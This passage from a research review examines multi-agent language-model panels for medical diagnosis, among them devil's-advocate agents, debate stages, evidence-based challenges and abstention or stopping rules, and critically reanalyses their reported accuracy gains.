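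A moderator agent rates each question as basic, intermediate or advanced, much as in MDAgents. On a basic question, the moderator answers alone. The Catfish Agent comments if it finds a gap in the reasoning, and the moderator then decides. On an intermediate question, the moderator recruits specialists and gives the Catfish Agent a specialty too. The specialists write first opinions and take turns responding to each other, while the Catfish Agent looks for contradictions, missing alternatives and weak justifications. On an advanced question, several teams work in sequence. The Catfish Agent invents a suitable role for itself, such as a senior cancer specialist with more than 20 years' experience, and the team has to respond to its challenge.

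The dissenting agent adjusts its tone to how firmly the other agents agree. If they are starting to converge on thin evidence, it gently suggests looking more widely. If they have reached a conclusion without solid support, it asks pointed questions about their assumptions. If they have agreed quickly and uncritically, it challenges them directly. Wang and colleagues reason that a panel may ignore a weak objection and that a strong one can derail a sound discussion.

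Discussion of an intermediate question ends when the agents agree or fall silent and two challenges in a row have failed to produce real disagreement, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. The two-challenge requirement is stricter than the rule in MedAgents, where a unanimous vote is enough. But the Catfish Agent runs on the same model as the other agents and reads the same case, so it may share their misconceptions. If it does, surviving two challenges is weak evidence that an answer is right. Its invented seniority might also help persuade the other agents, since models in *ROUNDS* often followed experienced clinicians who were wrong.

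In one published example, teams of agents had to choose the treatment that would most worsen the balance between radiotherapy's benefit and its harm. The first team chose cyclophosphamide, a toxic chemotherapy drug. The second chose drugs that block DNA repair, and the moderator agreed with the second team. The Catfish Agent then argued for the first team's answer, which was now the minority opinion, and the moderator switched to cyclophosphamide, the correct answer.

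In another example, a woman 28 weeks pregnant probably has a clot in her lung. The moderator chose a CT scan, the Catfish Agent objected that the radiation could harm the fetus, and the moderator switched to a different scan, which was the correct option. No agent had the diagnosis wrong here, and other examples concern vaccines or blood-pressure drugs. Better scores on such questions are therefore only indirect evidence about premature closure in diagnosis.

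### Silence among right and wrong answers

Wang and colleagues justify their design by measuring silent agreement in two earlier panels on difficult questions from two sets.

| Panel and question set | Silent share of all questions | Silent share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgents, MedQA | 64.0% | 61.9% |
| MDAgents, MedQA | 61.0% | 68.1% |
| MedAgents, PubMedQA | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| MDAgents, PubMedQA | 61.0% | 64.0% |

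They call silent agreement, in which no agent objects, a dominant type of failure because it occurred in more than 60% of wrong answers. But it also occurred in more than 60% of all answers. If silence were associated with error, it would be more common among wrong answers than among all answers. For MedAgents on MedQA it was slightly less common, so the panel was right slightly more often when no agent objected.

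The results for MDAgents on MedQA fit the theory better. MDAgents scored 36% on these questions with GPT-4o. If that was the model used here, the answers its agents gave without discussion were right about 29% of the time, and the answers they discussed were right about 48% of the time. But discussion might not have corrected the errors made without it, because agents that don't know enough to answer a question may also have nothing to say about it.

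Wang and colleagues report a statistically significant link between silence and error for both panels (P = 0.015 for MedAgents and 0.021 for MDAgents), but they do not name the question set. The MedAgents result is very unlikely to have come from MedQA, where the difference is tiny and in the opposite direction.

### What the Catfish Agent added

Wang and colleagues tested what the agent contributes by removing or changing it and rerunning GPT-4o on the difficult MedQA questions. They measured silence only on the questions the moderator had rated intermediate.

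| Catfish Agent | Accuracy, all questions | Silent, intermediate questions | Right when not silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 21 of 34 (61.8%) | 5 of 13 |
| Advises the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 (51.5%) | 6 of 16 |
| Joins the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 (33.3%) | 10 of 20 |
| Both, with a neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 (23.3%) | 15 of 33 |
| Both, with a varying tone | 50% | 6 of 35 (17.1%) | 16 of 29 |

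The rise from 36% to 50% is large, and the versions in between fall in a sensible order. But the set appears to contain 100 questions, so each percentage point is one question. An exact test that treats the first and last versions as separate samples gives a P value of about 0.06. Varying the tone added only five correct answers, which could easily be due to chance.

The silence figures are harder to use. The moderator rated between 30 and 43 questions as intermediate, depending on the run, so the 13 questions discussed without the Catfish Agent and the 29 discussed with it are different samples. Some of the fall in silence also comes from the full design adding an agent instructed to speak up. The table doesn't include accuracy on the silent questions, which would show how often the panel had been right to stay silent.

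The Catfish Agent experiment also lacks a control for the extra computation. Every challenge gives the other agents another chance to reconsider, and in Hao and colleagues' experiment GPT-4o changed many of its answers when it reconsidered alone. A fairer comparison would replace the Catfish Agent with an agent that asks the panel just as often to review its answer. Other ways of using computation did nearly as well on these questions. GPT-4o scored 45% when it played several characters by itself and 48% with AFlow, a program that searches for a good sequence of prompts.

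With o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, the full panel averaged 45% across nine sets of difficult questions, compared with 28% for the model alone. Wang and colleagues did not test an o3-mini panel without the Catfish Agent, so the gain could be due to other parts of the design.

The questions also favored a challenger. They come from MedAgentsBench, whose difficult questions were chosen partly by how well models performed on them. GPT-4o alone correctly answers only 32% of the questions drawn from MedQA, so a method that makes it change its answers has about two wrong answers to correct for every right one it could turn wrong.

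Wang and colleagues do not report how many right answers the Catfish Agent overturned. Their worked examples include successful corrections and one failed attempt, but none in which a right answer was lost. A net gain of 14 questions could come from 14 corrections and no losses, which would be strong evidence of improvement (P = 0.0001), or from 32 corrections and 18 losses, which could be chance (P = 0.065).

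The losses would matter more on easier questions. A challenger that corrects 30% of wrong answers and overturns 15% of right ones would raise accuracy from 36% to 50%, as happened in the experiment. The same challenger would lower accuracy from 89%, the audited panels' score on ordinary MedQA questions, to 79%. It would help only panels that are right less than two-thirds of the time, according to the formula in *PACE*.

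Assigning one agent to challenge the others might also help, largely regardless of what it argues, by making it responsible for checking alternative diagnoses. Without that assignment, each agent in a panel may leave the checking to the others.

### A challenger that can ask for tests

The Catfish Agent can only argue about the information already in the question. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built a panel that can also gather evidence. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that each start with two or three sentences about the patient. The panel can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate model holds the full case and reveals findings only on request. If the panel orders a test that the published case does not mention, that model makes up a plausible result.

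The panel, called MAI-DxO, is one language model playing five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate them.
- Dr. Challenger is the devil's advocate. It looks for anchoring and contradictory findings, and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.
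- Dr. Stewardship looks for cheaper ways to get the same information.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The panel commits to a diagnosis only when its certainty exceeds a threshold. The table compares the panel, which runs on OpenAI's o3 (2025), with o3 working alone.

| Setup | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
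| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel without a budget solved about ten more cases than o3 alone, but this difference is not statistically significant. It also cut costs by a statistically significant 40%. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain across all models was 11 points. However, the models working alone had only a short prompt that explained how to order tests and told them to gather enough information. Some of the gain might come from the panel's better instructions, such as keeping a list of three diagnoses, which a single agent could follow just as well.

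Nori and colleagues never ran the panel without Dr. Challenger. They give the role some of the credit after reading cases where the panel and o3 alone disagreed. In those cases, the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed course, whereas o3 seemed to anchor on its first impression.

The most detailed example gives little evidence that Dr. Challenger deserves a share of the credit. A patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. In the panel, Dr. Hypothesis, not Dr. Challenger, raised the possibility of a toxic exposure in the first round. The panel then asked the patient about hand sanitizer and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

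A published transcript shows Dr. Challenger's role more clearly. A 63-year-old woman was breathless and had thickened tissue around her heart and major blood vessels. The panel's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder. Dr. Challenger said that bone involvement would point to Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of immune cells, but agreed that a blood test for IgG4 was quicker and cheaper. When the result came back normal, the panel made Erdheim-Chester disease its leading diagnosis and ordered a biopsy and leg X-rays.

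This kind of challenge is more useful than a general request to reconsider because it names a rival disease and a finding that would support it. But the ranking changed only after the blood test, and a model that knew the true diagnosis made up that result. Sanghvi and colleagues criticize filling in missing findings this way because it can reveal the diagnosis. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the model's replies for Nori and colleagues concluded that none had given the diagnosis away.

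Sanghvi and colleagues also note that studies of medical panels, including this one, usually report the total gain but not what each agent contributed. Those contributions are hard to isolate. In their own tests, the agent that pointed out missing evidence lowered accuracy when added by itself, but removing it from the complete system also lowered accuracy, from 57.4% to 55.5%. A good test of Dr. Challenger would therefore remove it from the complete panel.

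Nori and colleagues do not say how many cases o3 solved alone but the panel got wrong. There could be many such cases even with a net gain of ten. Their set also contains no patients who were healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure false alarms. An agent that keeps suggesting further tests could do the most harm to these patients.

### A debate over which diagnoses to keep

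Two designs from 2026 turn disagreement into a formal debate, which was tested separately in each. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (Lv, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes DxChain, which reads hospital records and lists all of a patient's diagnoses, about 14 per patient in the heart-disease cases. After other agents draft the list, a judge agent marks the entries that look doubtful or wrong. An "Angel" agent then argues for each doubtful diagnosis and a "Devil" agent argues against it, and the judge decides whether to keep, drop or replace it.

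Lv and colleagues measured the effect of this final stage on 1,000 heart-disease cases, using GPT-4.1 mini.

| | Without the debate stage | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis correct | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Diagnoses listed per patient | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Share of listed diagnoses that match the record | 40.5% | 48.2% |
| Share of recorded diagnoses on the list | 49.4% | 46.9% |

The debate stage shortened the list of diagnoses, mostly by removing ones that did not match the hospital's record, but it did not improve the main diagnosis. By a rough estimate, the list lost 3.5 diagnoses per patient, of which 3.1 did not match the record and 0.4 did. That is a reasonable trade, although the estimate gives only net changes and includes anything the judge removed without a debate. For the main diagnosis, only the net loss of four cases in 1,000 is known. It could mean that four correct diagnoses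 became wrong and none were corrected, or that 54 became wrong and 50 were corrected.

The Devil's instructions help explain the result. They tell it to remove symptoms, duplicates and minor findings from the list, and to attack anything that is not a major disease. The paper also describes the Devil as looking for overlooked alternatives, but the instructions don't tell it to propose a disease that would explain the patient's illness better, so it can follow them perfectly and still leave a wrong main diagnosis in place.

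Pruning might even encourage premature closure, because a minor finding is sometimes the clue to the real disease. The instructions list mild anemia and a partly collapsed area of lung as examples of findings to discard if nobody is treating them. In the tuberculosis case, the faint opacities on the chest X-ray could easily have looked just as unimportant next to heart failure.

The devil's-advocate agent in *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) has to challenge every proposed diagnosis, but it may vote to remove one only if it has a specific counterargument from the clinical note. If the evidence is strong, it votes to keep the diagnosis. These more cautious instructions should protect well-supported diagnoses better than an order to be aggressive.

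### An opponent that has to point to the image

*Dialectic-Med* (Lu and Su, 2026) requires the opponent agent to base its objections on a medical image. A proponent agent suggests a diagnosis. The opponent then describes what would contradict it, and a separate image model scores how well each patch of the image matches that description. If the best matches are weak, the debate ends and the diagnosis stands. Otherwise, the opponent uses them to argue against the diagnosis, a mediator evaluates the argument, and the proponent revises or defends its answer. The debate lasts at most three turns.

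In the published example, the proponent read a chest X-ray as pneumonia and described patches of infection that were not there. The opponent pointed to a raised left diaphragm, a sign that the lung had lost volume. The panel changed its diagnosis to atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

Lu and Su removed parts of the system in turn, apparently using GPT-4o, and measured accuracy on two sets of questions about images.

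| Version | Chest X-rays | Mixed radiology images |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.5% | 78.2% |
| No opponent | 67.0% | 72.9% |
| Opponent without the image search | 63.2% | 69.3% |
| No mediator | 64.4% | 71.4% |
| Single agent | 60.5% | 66.5% |

Adding an opponent that argued without searching the image lowered scores by about four points on both sets. Lu and Su attribute this to the opponent inventing plausible objections, which spread errors instead of correcting them. If they are right, telling an agent to disagree can do harm unless it has evidence for its objections.

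The size of the effect is uncertain. Lu and Su report a spread of about 2.5 points around the full system's chest X-ray score but don't give the number of questions. Their chest X-ray scores for GPT-4o alone also conflict, at 60.5% in this comparison and 65.0% in the main results. The panel whose opponent did not search the image did worse than GPT-4o alone if the second score is used. The full system did better than GPT-4o alone on either score, and with GPT-5.1, the strongest model they tested, it raised accuracy from 68.1% to 76.3%.

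Lu and Su also varied how strong a visual match the opponent needed before it could object. At the default threshold of 0.3, accuracy on chest X-rays was 72.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 let the opponent object more often, and accuracy fell to 68.4%. They report a high rate of false rejections at 0.1 but give no counts. The share of invented findings hardly changed (6.8% against 6.5%), so accuracy probably fell because the opponent persuaded the panel to abandon correct diagnoses. At 0.6, where the opponent seldom objected, accuracy was 66.1%, about the same as with no opponent.

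The 0.3 threshold also restricts what can count as contrary evidence. An objection's strength is the average weight of the best-matching image patches, and the weights of all the patches in an image add up to 1. The average can therefore reach 0.3 only if it covers three patches or fewer, so a sign spread across both lungs would not qualify. Lu and Su also warn that the image model may miss nodules smaller than three millimeters. The woman with miliary tuberculosis had innumerable nodules of one or two millimeters, so this opponent might well not have challenged the diagnosis of heart failure.

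## Tests of evidence-based challenges and stricter stopping rules

An opponent can also take its objections from the medical literature. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang and colleagues tested ProbeGuard, a system that searches for evidence against unanimous answers. If an answer doesn't hold up well enough, the system abstains and refers the question to a clinician.

The votes came from Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. It answered each MedQA question eight times with the same prompt, so the votes are samples from one model, not the opinions of agents with different roles. All eight votes agreed in the first round on 746 questions, or 59% of the set, and the unanimous answer was wrong on 100 of them. On the harder MedXpertQA, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong.

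### Searching for evidence against a unanimous answer

When a vote is unanimous, the model writes two to four search queries for evidence that could contradict it, such as known exceptions or support for another option. A search program retrieves up to eight documents. The model then answers the question eight more times with these documents in the prompt. It receives a devil's-advocate instruction to re-examine the first answer but change it only if the evidence warrants it.

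One question describes a patient who develops a fever, a cough and a new shadow on the lung after a week in the hospital for a stroke. All eight initial answers named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, the usual cause of pneumonia caught outside a hospital, and none took the hospital stay into account. The search queries, however, were about pneumonia acquired in the hospital. With the retrieved documents in the prompt, all eight new answers correctly named *Staphylococcus aureus*.

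The researchers also ran three control versions to find out what makes the model change its answer. A majority counts as flipped if most of the eight new answers differ from the original majority answer.

| What the model received | Wrong majorities flipped (of 100) | Right majorities flipped (of 646) |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's-advocate instruction and counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Neutral instruction and counter-evidence | 12.0% | 3.6% |
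| Devil's-advocate instruction and unrelated documents | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Devil's-advocate instruction alone | 0% | 0% |

The instruction alone did not change any majority's answer, so nearly all of the effect came from the content of the documents. This is the clearest sign so far that a challenge needs to cite evidence to succeed. However, the test used only one cautiously worded instruction, and an agent that kept arguing might have had more success. The critical-review instruction in the contagion experiments did have a large effect, but the agent there was deciding whether to follow its peers, not whether to give up its own answer.

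Wrong majorities flipped at more than three times the rate of right ones, but there were far fewer of them, so the full challenge flipped 14 wrong majorities and about 27 right ones. A system that automatically adopted the new answer would lose about 27 correct answers and gain at most 14, since some wrong answers may have changed to other wrong answers. The neutral instruction flipped 12 wrong majorities and about 23 right ones.

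A flip works better as a warning. About a third of the 41 unanimous votes that flipped were wrong, compared with 13.4% of all unanimous votes. But a vote that holds against counter-evidence is only slightly reassuring, because most wrong votes did not flip, and 12.2% of the 705 that held were wrong.

Models also differ in how readily they change their answers when challenged. With Llama-3.1-8B, the challenge overturned 54% of wrong majority answers on one set of questions, but also up to 28% of right ones.

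### Deciding when to abstain

Whether ProbeGuard abstains on a unanimous vote depends on two measures. One is the keep rate, the share of the eight new answers that match the original. The other is how well the explanations for the original answers support each other. A separate language program compares the conclusions of every pair of explanations and estimates whether each follows from the other. Eight identical answers score low on this second measure if their explanations are incompatible.

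The system answers if the combined score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers chose using questions with known answers. For each of 20 candidate thresholds, they counted the n votes that scored above it and the E errors among those votes. They then calculated how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were at the limit α:

p = Pr[Binomial(n, α) ≤ E]

A threshold passes only if p is at most 0.00125, which is strict because many thresholds are tested at once. Of the thresholds that pass, ProbeGuard uses the one that lets it answer the most questions. With a 15% limit and 200 votes scoring above a threshold, an error rate at the limit would produce about 30 errors, but the threshold passes only if there are 15 or fewer.

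With at least 95% probability, this procedure keeps the true error rate among the answered questions at or below the limit. The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the later ones are independent draws from the same population, so a hospital could not rely on a threshold calibrated on exam questions and would have to recalibrate whenever its mix of patients changed.

The bound also applies to the average over all the questions, so the error rate in a particular department can exceed it. Under the 15% limit, the error rate among answered questions was 4.0% in endocrinology but 19.1% in emergency medicine, though the second figure is imprecise because there were only 42 unanimous emergency questions.

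On average across 50 random splits of the data, ProbeGuard answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. At these rates, it would answer 413 of all 746 unanimous questions, about 37 of them wrongly, and withhold 63 wrong answers and about 270 right ones. Withholding the same number at random would have withheld about 45 wrong answers, so the scores help, but not much.

Much of this caution comes from a shortage of calibration data. The unanimous votes were wrong 13.4% of the time, which is below the 15% error limit, but half of the 746 questions are too few to establish that with enough confidence. With more calibration questions, ProbeGuard answered 89%, and it could also meet a 10% limit, though only by answering 22%.

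On the unanimous questions, ProbeGuard's combined score ranked a randomly chosen right vote above a randomly chosen wrong one 68.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. The probabilities that the model had assigned to its own words did so 68.0% of the time and required no further calls. Using both raised the figure to 73.0%. On the full set of questions, however, the word probabilities did worse than chance.

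### Abstaining after a debate

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, let a system of three debating models, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, decline to answer. In each of four rounds, every model gives a probability for each of ten answer options, and the system averages each option's probabilities across the models. It keeps every option whose average is above a cutoff and answers only if exactly one remains. Otherwise it passes the question to a person, along with the remaining options. The researchers set the cutoff so that the options kept include the right answer at least 95% of the time.

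The test included 409 health questions. After the last round, the agents agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 67 of them, and the system flagged 59 of these. It also flagged 232 of the 335 questions they unanimously answered correctly. It flagged so many because the cutoff for these questions was an average probability of 0.8%, so an option the agents considered very unlikely could still block an answer.

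Across all eight subjects tested, the system flagged 82% of wrong unanimous answers and 32% of right ones. A simpler rule, abstaining whenever the leading option's average probability was below 95%, did about as well, flagging 79% of the wrong answers and 27% of the right ones. Unlike the simpler rule, the system also provides the list of remaining options and the 95% guarantee. But the guarantee holds only for a round chosen in advance, so it does not cover a panel that stops as soon as one option is left, which is how a panel would normally save time.

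### Blocking an early finish

Both of these systems start with a complete question. *EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) instead reveals a patient's record one section at a time and controls when an agent may stop reading. Its records are published cases divided into sections such as medical history, laboratory results and imaging. A diagnostician agent requests the sections, can consult an agent that searches medical texts, and reports the probability of each diagnosis as it goes.

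When the diagnostician tries to finish, a monitoring program checks two numbers. One is the entropy H of the diagnostician's probabilities, the measure Kim and colleagues applied to votes. The other is coverage, the share of the available sections that the diagnostician has opened. If H is too high or coverage too low, the program sends the diagnostician back to the record. To avoid endless searching, the program raises the limit on H by 0.05 with every step after the fifth and lowers the required coverage by one percentage point with every step after the tenth, to a minimum of 10%. The search ends after at most 50 steps.

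In the worked example, a patient has iron-deficiency anemia and hidden blood in the stool caused by a Meckel's diverticulum, a pouch in the small intestine that can lead to bleeding. An endoscopy had shown a pouch with an ulcer next to it, but a scan meant to detect this condition was negative. The diagnostician agent, running on the small model Ministral3-8B, tried to finish with H at 1.16 and coverage at 35%. The program blocked this because H was above the limit of 1.15 and coverage was too low. After checking more of the record, the agent finished with H at 0.88 and the right diagnosis. Without the program, it had stopped with H at 1.16 and a wrong diagnosis.

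H was only 0.01 over the limit, and one step later the limit would have been 1.20, leaving low coverage as the only obstacle to finishing. A limit of 1.15 is also loose, because an agent that splits its probability equally between two diagnoses has an H of 1 and could finish without deciding between them.

The entropy check does not catch an agent that is confident and wrong. The panel that counted one opinion three times put heart failure at 98.5%, which gives an H of about 0.11, so only the coverage check could have kept the panel working. But the coverage check counts only what is in the record. In the tuberculosis case, a team could have read every section available in the first three days without learning about the infliximab.

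Zeng and colleagues ran the system with and without the monitoring program. The table shows results for five of their seven models on 100 cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. The agent first gave a diagnosis in its own words and then chose from a list.

| Model | Finishes blocked | Own words, without → with | From a list, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 40% → 44% | 59% → 63% |
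| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63 | 46% → 50% | 62% → 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 40% → 43% | 56% → 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 492 | 7% → 10% | 30% → 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 159 | 2% → 3% | 29% → 31% |

Across all seven models and three sets of cases, the program never lowered accuracy. The average gain was about three points when the agent gave a diagnosis in its own words and three and a half when it chose one from a list. Most of the gains could be due to chance, since the 95% interval excluded zero in only 4 of 42 comparisons. Their consistent direction suggests a small real benefit, though the results aren't independent because the models all worked on the same cases. These are net gains, so the agent may still have abandoned some right diagnoses after being sent back.

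A stopping rule also cannot make up for a small model's weak diagnostic ability. The program blocked Qwen3-8B almost five times per case, yet the model named the disease unaided in only 10% of cases. After the program made Llama-3.1-8B look up a patient's family history, the model had the clues it needed but still could not tell two inherited cholesterol disorders apart.

### Asking what would change if a finding were absent

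Teachers of medicine sometimes test a diagnosis by asking students how it would change if an important finding were missing. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of agents built around this question. The panel alters the findings, whereas Moore and colleagues hid early notes to remove an opinion.

One agent picks the specialists and another proposes three possible diagnoses. For each diagnosis, every specialist identifies the findings that support it and writes altered versions of the case. It may delete a finding, reverse it, replace it, make it milder or more severe, or insert a new one. The specialist then diagnoses the altered case, and the system calculates a gap:

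gap = |probability of the original diagnosis in the original case − probability of the new diagnosis in the altered case|

In the tuberculosis case, a specialist might replace the high heart-failure marker result with a normal one. If the probability of heart failure then fell from 80% to 30%, the panel would know from the 50-point gap how much its diagnosis depended on one blood test.

The formula can miss the most important changes, those where the diagnosis switches to a different disease. If the original case gives heart failure at 80% and the altered one gives tuberculosis at 80%, the gap is zero. You et al. partly compensate by also scoring how different the two diagnoses are when they choose which altered cases to show the specialists.

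The discussion ends when at least three-quarters of the specialists agree. If they never do, a judge agent chooses from the three diagnoses proposed at the start. Limiting the judge to those three also risks premature closure. If tuberculosis was not among them, the judge could not choose it, whatever the results from altered cases.

The panel had the highest average accuracy with all seven models tested. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 39.0% over three sets of cases, 13.2 percentage points more than the same model reasoning step by step on its own. With m1, a small medical model, the gain was only 2.2 points. Removing the altered cases reduced Llama's accuracy from 43.3% to 23.3%, the largest drop from removing any part of the system. But this test used only 30 cases, so the drop is equivalent to going from 13 correct answers to 7. An exact paired test gives a P value of 0.03 if six answers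 changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, but 0.11 if eight changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right.

The published example concerns a man with fluid in his lungs after a severe brain hemorrhage. The lung specialist agent first diagnosed acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. The altered cases helped show that findings such as frothy secretions fit both this diagnosis and the correct one, fluid caused by the brain injury. But the specialist switched to the correct diagnosis after a neurosurgeon agent and an independent clinician agent, which does not alter cases, pointed to the timing of the brain injury. The case description also stated that nothing else could explain the fluid.

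Specialist agents running on Llama corrected more wrong diagnoses than they spoiled right ones. It is harder to say whether they anchored less. Two physicians compared 12 pairs of explanations, each with one from the panel and one from the same model working alone. They preferred the panel's in two-thirds of their judgments, but marked nine instances of anchoring-related bias in the panel's explanations and ten in the single model's. The panel made fewer mistakes about causes (four against seven) but had slightly more omissions (four against three) and one case of excessive investigation.

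### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | Computing | Cases left unanswered | Right answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeGuard, 15% limit | One call for queries, a search and eight new answers per unanimous vote | 45% of unanimous votes | About 270 of 646 withheld |
| Debate with abstention, health questions | 12 calls per question, including the debate | 66% | 69% of right unanimous answers flagged after the last round |
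| EviDx | Extra steps, up to 50 in total | None | Unknown, because only net gains are available |
| Counterfactual panel | Several altered cases per specialist in every round | None | Fewer lost than corrected, with Llama |

ProbeGuard's challenge added a median of 114 seconds per question to the 72 seconds the system needed for its first answer. The counterfactual panel was so expensive to run that You and colleagues limited their main tests to between 50 and 100 cases per set. The safety prompt that Handler and colleagues tested adds only a few sentences and no extra model calls. Most models lost little accuracy with it, so a hospital would have reason to try it first, although the models still answered almost half of the questions that had no right option.

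None of these evaluations measured unnecessary medical tests. ProbeGuard and the two panels used fixed cases, and EviDx opened existing results, which places no burden on patients. On a ward, requiring more evidence would often mean ordering another scan or drawing more blood.

*Safe to Stop?* (Wu and Rus, 2026) counted tests, using a single agent and the records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain. At each stage, a separate program estimated the risk that the agent's current diagnosis was wrong. The system then accepted the diagnosis, ran the next test the agent had proposed, or referred the patient to a clinician.

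| Who decides when to stop | Patients diagnosed | Errors among them | Tests per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 100% | 30.8% | 1.53 |
| The risk-based rule | 78.8% | 16.9% | 0.68 |

The rule reduced both errors and tests, mostly by having the agent refer some patients instead of diagnosing them. Of the 367 patients in the comparison, the agent misdiagnosed about 113 when it decided for itself. Under the rule, it misdiagnosed about 49 and referred 78. The referrals could account for the entire reduction in errors if the agent would have misdiagnosed enough of those patients.

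More evidence did not reliably help this agent. Its error rate was 28.3% with the patient's history alone and 34.3% after every available test, so a rule that forced it to keep testing would have increased its errors. Wu and Rus call their results exploratory because they had already seen the answers for these patients while developing the method. Their rule met its targets for both errors and referrals in only six of the 20 ways they split their development data.

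Withholding a correct diagnosis also does less harm than overturning it. Reviewing a withheld case takes a clinician's time, but an overturned diagnosis becomes a misdiagnosis unless someone catches it. This favors using a challenge to make the system abstain, provided that a clinician is available and starts with an open mind. Wang and colleagues propose sending the clinician the counter-evidence and the record of any disagreement, but have not tested whether clinicians find this useful. If the referral also names the withheld diagnosis, it could anchor the clinician.
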